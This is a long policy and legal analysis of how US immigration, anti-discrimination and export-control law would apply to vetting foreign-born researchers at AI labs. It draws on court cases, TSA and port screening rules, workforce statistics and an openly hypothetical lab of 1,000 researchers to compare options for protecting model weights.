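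The Court said that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects everyone in the country, even those there unlawfully. But it said that Congress regularly makes rules for non-citizens that would be unacceptable for citizens. Because such rules can affect foreign relations and may have to change with world events, the Court said judges should review them only narrowly.

Under *Diaz*, a challenger needs a principled reason to reject the line Congress drew that would still allow Congress to draw a different one. Showing that Congress could have chosen a fairer line isn't enough. The Court accepted that the five-year requirement might be longer than necessary and might cause hardship, but found it sufficient that people who met the test could be presumed to have closer ties to the United States.

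This reasoning helps the government defend rules that exempt green-card holders, such as the select-agent and weapons-laboratory bars. Under *Diaz*, Congress can generalize even though some green-card holders may have weaker ties to America than, for example, a Chinese physicist on an H-1B visa.

However, *Diaz* was about an insurance benefit, and *Hampton* was about the government's own jobs. The Court didn't decide in either case whether Congress could bar every non-citizen, including green-card holders, from a whole private industry. In *Diaz* it mentioned federal laws restricting non-citizens' private employment as examples of unequal treatment, but it didn't rule on them. A bar on visa holders in a few sensitive jobs would be much easier to defend than a bar on all non-citizens at AI companies.

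States have less freedom than the federal government to exclude non-citizens from jobs, because immigration is a federal responsibility. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down New York's citizenship requirement for permanent jobs in its competitive civil service and Connecticut's ban on non-citizen lawyers. California would therefore struggle to defend a law that let only citizens work at AI labs.

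### The airport screeners' challenge

Congress imposed the citizenship rule for airport screeners, so the Court's objection to the Civil Service Commission in *Hampton* did not apply. Nine screeners from Los Angeles and San Francisco sued in January 2002. Eight had green cards, and the ninth was a US national from American Samoa. They pointed out that non-citizens could still work as pilots, mechanics and baggage handlers. Non-citizens could also serve in the National Guard, whose armed members were then guarding the screening stations.

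Judge Robert Takasugi of the U.S. District Court refused to dismiss the case in November 2002. His *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim* applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He agreed that aviation security was a compelling interest, but he couldn't conclude that early that excluding every non-citizen was the least restrictive way to protect it.

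The government asked Judge Takasugi to defer to Congress, as the Supreme Court had in *Diaz*. He declined because *Diaz* was about immigration policy, while the screener rule also excluded American Samoans, who are not immigrants. He added that a total ban was harsher than the waiting period in *Diaz*. Courts also let governments reserve some public roles, such as policing, for citizens, but Takasugi thought screeners had too little discretion for their job to qualify.

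Two days later he blocked the government from enforcing the rule against the nine plaintiffs. According to The Nation, his order did not help the more than 8,000 other immigrant screeners who lost their jobs. The ACLU's *Federal Court in CA Blocks Government from Denying Airport Screener Jobs* says most of the affected screeners were out of work by then.

Congress soon made US nationals eligible, which removed Takasugi's best reason for not deferring to it. In *Gebin v. Mineta* (2003), the Ninth Circuit canceled his order and told him to reconsider it in light of the change, without deciding whether the citizenship rule was constitutional. No higher court appears to have decided that since, and the rule is still in force.

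Takasugi's point about total bans still has some merit. But the government could reply that most screeners are federal employees, and that the Ninth Circuit had already let President Ford reserve federal jobs for citizens and nationals. That reply would be weaker if the ban covered researchers at a private lab.

### Pilots whom TSA called a threat

Courts are also reluctant to overrule a security agency's judgment about an individual. Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie were Saudi pilots who flew abroad on American licences. In August 2002 TSA told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, that both men were security risks, and the FAA moved to revoke their licences.

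The pilots appealed. In January 2003 the agencies dropped the case and, without public comment, issued new rules requiring the FAA to suspend any pilot TSA reported as a threat. TSA applied the rules to both men the same day. TSA later gave them the documents it could release, but its reasons were classified, so they could do little more than deny being dangerous.

The pilots lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004). The judges accepted that the risk of further attacks justified skipping public comment. They also read the classified reports in private and found enough evidence to support TSA's decision. On due process, they weighed the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft outside the US against the government's interest in stopping terrorists from using planes as weapons, and found the pilots' interest slight.

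The court did not decide whether two Saudis living abroad had any constitutional rights. It held that even if they did, a chance to reply in writing and a fresh review by a senior official were enough. Unseen evidence is hard to rebut, but the court had already rejected that complaint from groups that the State Department listed as terrorist organizations.

The pilots asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2004) urged it not to. The *Jifry* ruling stood, and the D.C. Circuit (2023) relied on it again in a case about the No Fly List. Congress had written the automatic process into law in December 2003, six months before the ruling. *Reviewing a Security Threat Determination*, from the pilots' association AOPA, warns members that the FAA will immediately revoke all of a pilot's certificates if TSA reports a threat.

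Alberto Ardila Olivares, a Venezuelan pilot, did slightly better. The US had imprisoned him for a drug conspiracy and deported him in 2010. TSA let him train at a flight school in France in 2011 but refused a second request in 2014, telling him by email only that it could not determine that he posed no threat.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration* (2016), the judges agreed that TSA's refusal email broke the law, which requires an agency to briefly explain a refusal. They would normally have sent the case back, but TSA had since produced its internal records and a sworn statement from the responsible official, so they thought a new explanation would add nothing.

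TSA had relied on Olivares's conviction, an old suspicion of gun trafficking in Aruba, and signs that he still had an address in Massachusetts. Olivares replied that the address was his brother's and that the Aruba incident was nearly two decades old. The court upheld the refusal because TSA needed only a reasonable explanation for seeing a risk, not proof that he would do harm. The court also warned agencies not to count on explaining their decisions after someone sues.

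A foreign researcher living in California would have a better case than these pilots. Under *Diaz*, due process protects her, and she could lose her livelihood in the place where she lives. A court might therefore require the government to give her a fuller explanation before taking away her access.

Better procedures help a non-citizen worker only if she disputes the facts. As Justice William Rehnquist noted in his *Hampton* dissent, the plaintiffs all admitted that they were not citizens, so there were no disputed facts to resolve at a hearing. Port and airport workers whose immigration status disqualifies them face the same problem when they appeal.

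### Whom employers may not turn away

In 1986 Congress began penalizing employers that hired unauthorized immigrants. The same act created 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which bans some discrimination based on citizenship. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* says the provision reflects concern for both American workers and immigrants with permission to work.

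The US Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020) covers hiring, firing, and recruitment or referral for a fee. It protects anyone with permission to work from discrimination based on national origin, but it protects only a "protected individual" from discrimination based on citizenship status. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists citizens, US nationals, refugees, asylees and recent green-card holders as the protected groups.

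Green-card holders generally lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years. A researcher who has had a green card for 20 years may therefore have less protection than one who got hers last spring. Congress apparently wanted to protect people who had settled in the country and were moving toward citizenship.

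That would also explain why most visa holders are not on the list, since the government admits them temporarily. Section 1324b doesn't stop an AI lab from rejecting an H-1B worker because of her status, and many employers refuse to sponsor visas. Asylum applicants and people with temporary protected status are not on the list either, even though they are allowed to work for any employer.

Visa holders may still have a claim under 42 U.S.C. 1981, a post-Civil War civil-rights law that gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Some federal courts have let non-citizens use it against private employers that rejected them because of their immigration status. State law may further limit how a lab can treat visa holders.

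Section 1324b also protects Americans from employers that prefer visa holders. Facebook agreed in 2021 to pay up to about $14 million after the Justice Department accused it of reserving jobs for visa holders it wanted to sponsor for green cards. But an employer may prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

The section does not mention which projects an employee may work on. The law is therefore less clear about a lab that hires a refugee but denies her access to its model weights than about one that refuses to hire her, although she might have a claim if the restriction in effect forced her out.

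Despite the ban on citizenship discrimination, an employer may discriminate by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also do so if the Attorney General determines that this is essential for doing business with a government agency.

### National origin and Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans companies with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin. The ban covers pay, assignments and other working conditions as well as hiring. A lab would risk a Title VII claim if it let Canadian visa holders work with model weights but refused Chinese visa holders in the same jobs, or if it kept a Chinese-born American from working with the weights.

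The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII doesn't generally forbid employers from requiring citizenship, because citizenship differs from national origin. A citizenship requirement can still be illegal if the employer uses it as a cover for excluding people of a particular national origin. For example, if a lab routinely waived its citizens-only rule for Europeans, a rejected Chinese applicant could cite those waivers as evidence.

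Title VII has its own security exception. An employer may refuse someone a job if the position, or access to the workplace, is subject to a national-security requirement that the person doesn't meet. The requirement must come from a security program under a federal statute or executive order, so a policy written by a lab's own security team doesn't count.

### Employers who misread the export rules

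Justice Department investigators have found that some companies broke section 1324b because they mistakenly thought export law required them to hire only citizens (*How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws*, 2024).

Export law exempts green-card holders, refugees and asylees, as Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying with US Export Control Laws* (2023) notes. The dual-use rules define "foreign person" partly by reference to the list of protected people in section 1324b. An employer that applies the export rules correctly therefore has no export-control reason to reject anyone section 1324b protects.

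The Justice Department took action against General Motors for combining its export checks with its checks of new hires' right to work, and for requiring green-card holders to show foreign passports when export law gave it no reason to ask for them. The department announced the action in April 2023, alongside the first version of its export guidance, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. export controls compliance while avoiding immigration-related discrimination* (2023).

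General Motors settled for $365,000 and, according to the National Law Review, had to separate the two processes, stop demanding the passports and train its staff. An employer may still ask about status to find out whether it needs an export licence, but it should do so separately from checking a new hire's right to work.

In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and asylees from applying for jobs, and of refusing to hire them, between 2018 and 2022. It said SpaceX had wrongly claimed that under export law it could hire only citizens and green-card holders. SpaceX denied discriminating and challenged the administrative court assigned to the case, arguing that the court's judges were more independent of the president than the Constitution allows. A federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings that November.

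The Justice Department moved to drop the case in February 2025, so no judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. Other companies can't treat this as permission to discriminate, because section 1324b didn't change. The law firm Covington noted in *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) that the department had kept investigating such misreadings since 2019. The current administration may be less interested in cases brought for refugees, but a later one could pursue them again.

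### Confidential checks in California

Even a lab that treats every applicant alike may be unable to check them in secret. Most leading AI labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

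Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can keep companies from checking applicants for foreign influence. He doesn't think an applicant should see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. A spy could use it to learn which part of her story investigators doubted, and might work out who had talked to them.

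Most people who ask to see the report investigators wrote about them won't be spies. An honest engineer might discover that the investigators had confused him with another man of the same name. If he never sees the report, he may lose the job without knowing why.

California's law allows some secret inquiries. Employers don't have to notify someone in advance if they already suspect that person of misconduct, so Google could presumably have hired investigators to look into Linwei Ding without telling him once it found his uploads. A lab's own staff can also call references and read public sources, although California requires employers to share certain public records that they collect themselves. The law therefore mainly hinders screening of people whom nobody suspects yet, which is the kind of check Lyons wants.

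Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a small number of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. Until then, a lab that commissions such reports has to assume that applicants may read them.

### How a federal rule can make a refusal lawful

Suppose an Iranian scientist has won asylum in the US but doesn't have a green card yet. The table shows whether five employers could reject her because of her citizenship status.

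| Job | May the employer reject her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software work at an AI lab with its own citizens-only policy | No | Section 1324b protects asylees |
| Work with export-controlled chip technology | No | The employer doesn't need a licence to show it to an asylee |
| Research on anthrax | It must | The select-agent law bars Iranian nationals without green cards |
| Screening bags for the private contractor at San Francisco airport | It must | Congress requires screeners to be citizens or US nationals |
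| Work under a government contract that requires citizens | Yes | Section 1324b has an exception for such contracts |

Her record and abilities are the same in every row. If the anthrax laboratory rejected her for the same reason when she applied for a job studying harmless yeast, it would break the law, because the select-agent rule doesn't cover yeast. The San Francisco contractor also could not legally apply the screeners' citizenship rule to its accountants.

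If Congress required citizenship for anyone who handles the weights of advanced AI models, the lab in the first row could lawfully reject her for those jobs too. She could challenge the law under the Constitution, but after *Diaz* she would probably have a difficult case.

A request from an official would not protect the lab in the same way. A letter from the senators who want Chinese nationals out of the national laboratories would not make a private employer's discrimination lawful, and neither would a company's voluntary promise to the Commerce Department. A federal rule would protect the lab only for the exclusions it required. If Congress barred only visa holders from handling model weights, a lab that also turned away refugees as a precaution would be doing what the Justice Department accused SpaceX of doing.

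## The same rules applied to an AI lab's staff

The leading AI labs don't publish how many of their researchers are citizens, green-card holders or visa holders, and Just Security confirms that company-level figures are not public. Estimates of whom a vetting rule would exclude therefore have to rely on counts of birthplace, education and visa filings, which don't give the full breakdown by status.

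### Who works at the labs

The often-quoted figure that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023 comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The study covers a narrower group than the staff of AI labs. CSET listed the 100 US-affiliated authors with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score based on how many heavily cited papers someone has. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people, and CSET recorded where each of them worked in September 2022.

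About 74% of the 217 held university posts while they were publishing, and most were late in their careers or had retired. Lab researchers are presumably much younger. "Foreign-educated" also includes anyone who attended high school or earned a degree abroad, so a Texan with a master's from Oxford could count. CSET may also have missed some people, because it did not class anyone as foreign if their background was unclear. It found that 50 of the researchers came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan, but it made no claim about anyone's immigration status. Someone who arrived from Beijing in 1985 and naturalized in 1998 would count toward the 70%, but the rules on non-citizens would not apply to her.

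Newer counts group people who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they took their first degree. The table covers only authors at American companies and universities.

| Conference | First degree from China | First degree from the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 37% |
| 2025 | About 35% | About 35% |

The 2019 figures appear in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the 2022 figures appear in VnExpress's *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The Economist produced the 2025 figures from a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The small drop after 2022 may not mean much, since different people drew the samples.

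A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but went to college at Berkeley, so this method would count him as American. NeurIPS authors may also differ from lab staff, because the most advanced American labs are secretive about their research. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That group included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may be higher.

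When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence team in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reports that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. But 11 star recruits are a small and unusual sample, and "immigrant" includes people who have since become citizens.

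Many foreign researchers have probably been in the US long enough to get green cards or citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019, but did not record their immigration status. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies. Only ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, including Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI lab Moonshot.

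The best evidence on citizenship itself is about new graduates. Non-citizens earn nearly half of American PhDs in fields relevant to AI, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). Some will have naturalized by the time they are senior researchers.

### What the H-1B filings measure

Visa filings concern immigration status, but the number of filings is not a headcount. To hire an H-1B worker, an employer first asks the Labor Department to certify an application about the job's pay and conditions. It then petitions USCIS for the worker, and some certified applications never lead to a visa.

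Business Today (2026), citing a Business Insider analysis, reported these certified applications for January to March, the second quarter of the government's fiscal year.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 59 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 |
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 |

Over the same period, filings fell steeply at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The increases at Anthropic and OpenAI look large partly because both companies started with so few filings.

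Many of these filings may not be for researchers. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026) examined applications for new employment at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple during the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. About 60% were for software developers and 6% for computer and information research scientists. Software developers at a lab may still have access to model weights, so a vetting rule could matter as much for them as for scientists.

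Approvals come closer to a count of people. USCIS approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Some may have left or obtained green cards, and the figure omits anyone on an O-1 visa or on practical training after a degree.

The numbers could soon change again. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions. A federal judge threw out the fee in June 2026, and the government has appealed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The administration has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee, and employers would have to pay both if both survive.

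### Seven employees, six rules

Suppose each rule in turn controlled who could work with a lab's model weights, and seven employees applied for access. All have clean records, genuine documents and no ties to a foreign government. One is an asylum applicant from Uganda whose student visa expired while her claim was pending.

"Conditions" means an extra step or limit that a US-born citizen would not face. For the last column, suppose also that Commerce required a licence to export the weights to any country.

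| Employee | Port card (49 CFR 1572.105) | Airport badge (lawful status and permission to work) | Nuclear plant (10 CFR 73.56) | Select agents (18 U.S.C. 175b) | Weapons laboratories (section 3112) | Export-licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | Admitted: US national | Admitted: citizen | Admitted if judged trustworthy | Admitted: not a restricted person | Admitted: citizen | Admitted: not a foreign person |
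| Naturalized citizen born in China | Admitted: US national | Admitted: citizen | Admitted if judged trustworthy | Admitted: China isn't designated | Admitted: exempt as a US citizen | Admitted: not a foreign person |
| Saudi green-card holder | Admitted: paragraph (a)(1) | Admitted: lawful status | Admitted if judged trustworthy | Admitted: Saudi Arabia isn't designated | Admitted: Saudi Arabia isn't covered | Admitted: not a foreign person |
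| Chinese H-1B holder | Conditions: (a)(7), card ends with the job or visa | Conditions: badge ends with permission to work | Conditions: (d)(3), plant validates status | Admitted: China isn't designated | Barred: covered nation, no green card | Conditions: licence for China |
| British O-1 holder | Conditions: (a)(7), card ends with the job or visa | Conditions: badge ends with permission to work | Conditions: (d)(3), plant validates status | Admitted: Britain isn't designated | Admitted: Britain isn't covered | Conditions: licence or exception |
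| Iranian F-1 graduate | Barred: F-1 isn't in (a) | Conditions: badge ends with permission to work | Conditions: (d)(3), plant validates status | Barred: clause (G) | Barred: covered nation, no green card | Conditions: licence for Iran |
| Ugandan asylum applicant | Barred: pending claims aren't in (a) | Barred on a strict reading: no lawful status | Conditions: plant checks permission to work | Barred on a strict reading: unlawfully present | Admitted: Uganda isn't covered | Conditions: licence for Uganda |

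The asylum applicant's airport and select-agent results both depend on whether someone with a pending claim and no other status is in the country lawfully, which is disputed. TSA may be more lenient in practice than the table suggests, since Daysi Rocha-Cruz, the Boston cabin cleaner with a pending asylum claim, presumably passed its assessment.

The British researcher may not need a licence. Just Security notes that existing exceptions let companies release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without one, and that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Whether an exception would cover model weights would depend on how Commerce wrote the control.

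Being barred from one program does not reliably mean being barred from the others. The Ugandan could enter Los Alamos, perhaps after a background review, but could not get the card needed to walk unescorted through the port of Houston.

### A lab of 1,000 researchers

To see how many people each rule would exclude, take an invented lab with the staff below.

| Status | Researchers | From China | From Iran |
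|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizens | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Naturalized citizens | 150 | 80 | 0 |
| Green-card holders | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| H-1B, O-1, L-1 and TN holders | 240 | 100 | 5 |
| F-1 graduates with permission to work | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Asylum applicants | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |

These shares are guesses that loosely fit the evidence. The lab is 65% foreign-born, a little below CSET's figure. Half its researchers are non-citizens, about the same share as among new PhDs. 30% come from China, which is between The Economist's figures for GPT-5 contributors and for NeurIPS authors. Nobody comes from Russia, Cuba or North Korea.

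The least certain number is probably the 200 green-card holders, so the last two columns below repeat the calculation assuming that half the green-card holders of each nationality are still on H-1B visas. That could be the case at a younger lab, or at any lab if green cards stay as hard to get as they became in 2026.

| Rule | Barred | On conditions | Barred, fewer green cards | On conditions, fewer green cards |
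|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port list of statuses | 60 | 240 | 60 | 340 |
| Airport check of lawful status | 0 to 10 | 290 to 300 | 0 to 10 | 390 to 400 |
| Nuclear plant's individual judgment | 0 | 300 | 0 | 400 |
| Select-agent nationality bar | 10 to 20 | 0 | 15 to 25 | 0 |
| Weapons-laboratory ban | 130 | 0 | 185 | 0 |
| Export-licence rule | 0 | 300 | 0 | 400 |
| Senators' proposed ban on Chinese nationals, green-card holders included | 220 | 0 | 220 | 0 |
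| Citizens and nationals only | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The port list bars the 50 F-1 graduates and the 10 asylum applicants. The weapons-laboratory ban excludes the 120 Chinese and 10 Iranian researchers on visas. If half the green-card holders were on H-1B visas instead, the laboratory ban would exclude another 50 Chinese and 5 Iranian researchers, for a total of 185. The number barred by the port list would stay the same, because TSA accepts both H-1B workers and green-card holders.

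Two of the zeros are misleading. A nuclear-style check bars nobody automatically, but a reviewing official would refuse some people, and there are no public figures for estimating how many. The export rule would require the lab to file 300 licence applications and keep each person away from the weights until officials decided. If the government refused every Chinese applicant, the export rule would exclude 120 people, almost as many as the weapons-laboratory ban.

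### What a green card changes

All six rules in the comparison of employees admit the Saudi green-card holder on much the same terms as a citizen. A green card matters even more for people from the named countries. Three of the rules refuse the Iranian graduate, but none would if the graduate had a green card.

Many people misunderstood whom the June 2026 order covered. Rumors spread that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at Anthropic, could no longer use the company's models because he was not an American. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful* reported that he had a green card and so fell outside the order, although Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone anyway. At the invented lab, Lutnick's term "foreign person" would have covered 300 researchers, while Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national," taken literally, would have covered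 all 500 non-citizens.

A rule that exempts green-card holders excludes fewer people but protects only weakly against theft. Linwei Ding, for example, probably had a green card when he began copying Google's files.

When someone gets a green card also depends on factors unrelated to trustworthiness. Congress limits how many green cards can go each year to people born in any one country, and Chinese demand far exceeds the limit. A Chinese-born engineer will therefore often wait longer than a British-born colleague hired on the same day. A rule that exempts green-card holders can treat people differently by birthplace even if it never mentions birthplace.

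### Visa holders and Chinese nationals

No rule in the comparison bars every visa holder. The British O-1 holder passes all six with some paperwork, while the Iranian graduate fails three. Most of the conditions on visa holders end access when the visa or job ends. That suits a port, but a lab has more reason to worry about what a researcher does while her visa is valid.

Tying access to visa status also makes the lab more dependent on the government. In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel," Rahman reports. If access to model weights depended on visa status, an agency could stop a project by canceling or delaying a few visas, without making any finding about the people involved.

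The 300 researchers from China include citizens, green-card holders and visa holders, so the effect of a ban depends heavily on its form. The weapons-laboratory version would exclude the 120 visa holders, or 40% of the group. The senators' version would also exclude the 100 green-card holders, for a total of 220. Neither would affect the 80 naturalized citizens. Beijing might pressure any of the 300 through relatives, and a ban on visa holders would miss 180 of them. However, the 120 it covered would probably be the most likely to take what they know back to China.

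The select-agent rule would exclude ten Iranians and, on a strict reading, ten asylum applicants, but no one from China.

### Stolen weights can't be recalled

If TSA learns that a dockworker is dangerous, it can cancel his card and the port can keep him out. This works because he would have to be at the port to cause the harm TSA fears. Once someone has copied a model's weights, canceling their access doesn't stop them from using the copy, and the lab may not notice the theft because the original is still in place. Dangerous pathogens are the closest comparison, since a thief can grow more from a small sample. But the thief would still need a laboratory and the skill to keep the sample alive, and couldn't send it over the internet.

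For a lab, then, what matters is the chance that even one person steals the weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 citizens and green-card holders would do so, and that visa holders and asylum applicants were ten times as likely. If all 1,000 researchers could copy the weights and acted independently, the chance of at least one theft would be:

1 − (0.9999^700 × 0.999^300) ≈ 31%

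Excluding the 300 people without citizenship or green cards would cut that to about 7%. If the lab instead let only 50 researchers copy the weights, with the same mix of immigration statuses as the whole staff, the chance would fall to about 2%. Even with an assumption very unfavorable to visa holders, the number of people with access matters more than their immigration status. Ports and airports can't limit access as much, because they need thousands of people inside the fence to load ships and aircraft.

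### A lab has no single gate

The port, airport and nuclear rules are designed for workers who have to enter a place. A port can draw its secure area on a map, and someone without a card can often go in with an escort. Much AI research happens on computers that staff access remotely. It is hard to escort someone through a remote session, although the lab can record what they do.

A thief may not need a job at the lab either. Metz and Tan report that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about how the company designed its technology. No check on employees would have stopped an outsider from breaking in this way.

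One security advantage of remote work is that a computer system can let a researcher run experiments on a model without letting her download it, whereas a badge usually just lets her into a room or keeps her out. The Chinese H-1B holder could then do much of her work without the kind of access that the weapons-laboratory ban is meant to prevent. The figures for the invented lab are based on every researcher needing access to the weights. If only 50 did, in the same mix as the whole staff, the ban would exclude six or seven people instead of 130.

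Limits on file access don't cover what researchers remember. A baggage handler who loses his badge knows little that another country would want, but a researcher may know which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. If a visa holder lost her job because of a new rule, she could have to leave the country. Rahman reports that the administration wants to end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay after losing a job, so she might have to leave almost immediately. An employer or government in her home country could then ask her what she had learned.

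## Options for vetting foreign staff at AI labs

### What the labs do now

Leading AI labs already screen their own staff for spies, although they have no federal vetting program like those for ports and nuclear plants. Citing a Financial Times investigation, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

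AI labs' counterintelligence teams are growing quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. The category is probably broad. For example, Anthropic has been advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer, who would presumably work more on outside hackers than on risks from staff.

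Labs also limit where employees can go. Meta's superintelligence researchers work in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. These limits depend on a person's job, so they apply to both citizens and non-citizens.

In its share filing, Anthropic says applicants with false identities have targeted it, and warns that foreign states or competitors could pressure staff after they join. Checks aimed only at non-citizens would not reliably solve either problem. A spy posing convincingly as a US citizen would not be checked, and an employee first threatened in her third year would have passed the checks honestly.

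AI labs say little publicly about how they vet staff. Anthropic told the Financial Times that its vetting was strict, which could mean anything from a few calls to former employers to an investigation like the one for a security clearance. That description also leaves open whether Chinese applicants get more scrutiny than Canadian ones. Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies about vetting in spring 2026.

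### The government's offer of help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to partner with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The help the agencies may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting."

This could be valuable because the government has files on suspected spies and on visa applicants that a lab can't see. Since visa records are confidential, the most practical arrangement may be the one Just Security suggests, in which the government keeps the sensitive information and gives the lab only a recommendation about a person's access.

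The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships. They could have met that deadline without vetting anyone, because vetting is only one of several kinds of help they may offer. It is unclear whether any lab has had employees checked this way.

A lab might also hesitate to accept, because if it gave the Pentagon a list of its foreign researchers, it would have to trust the department not to use the list in a future dispute. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was among the concerns behind the department's conflict with the company, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

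At the start of October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It has four members and will coordinate the government's work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, which could become the labs' main contact on vetting because his office is also responsible for the partnerships.

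The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan a few days later. In the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities and promised to keep working with private companies. A bipartisan bill made public on October 22 concerns distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026), so it would do little about an employee who hides a recorder in a meeting room.

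### Barring foreign persons from frontier models

Administration officials reportedly dropped this idea before the June executive order on AI, but its supporters have a serious argument. A single theft of model weights could be irreversible, and no background check can identify everyone who will later give in to pressure. A flat rule also means officials don't have to guess which governments are spying. For example, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI is Saudi, and Saudi Arabia is not on the terrorism list or the weapons laboratories' list.

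After the arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire went further and said that technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft."

But a bar on foreign persons would not have covered Alfozan, who had a green card and had lived in the US for more than a decade (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). A citizens-only rule would have covered him, but it would exclude 500 people instead of 300 at the hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers. Section 1324b would also stop a lab from adopting such a rule on its own.

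A ban on using the models would also be much broader than a ban on copying them. Most researchers never need to download the weights, but many need to run experiments on the newest model and would have little reason to stay if they couldn't. Using the models does carry some risk, because a lab's internal models are often more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards. That is a good reason to record what employees ask the models and to restrict a few kinds of test, but it hardly justifies preventing a British engineer from using a model to fix her code.

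### Barring visa holders from designated countries

A narrower ban could copy the rule at the nuclear weapons laboratories. That would bar the 130 Chinese and Iranian visa holders at the hypothetical lab. Congress has already imposed this restriction once, and courts would probably let it do so again.

The ban would also focus on the country that worries American officials most. China has AI companies that could use stolen weights immediately, and its police can pressure the families of many people who work at American labs. The senators who want Chinese nationals out of the national laboratories argue that vetting can't reveal who will be compelled to help Beijing. If they are right, a rule based on nationality at least avoids the need to identify those people.

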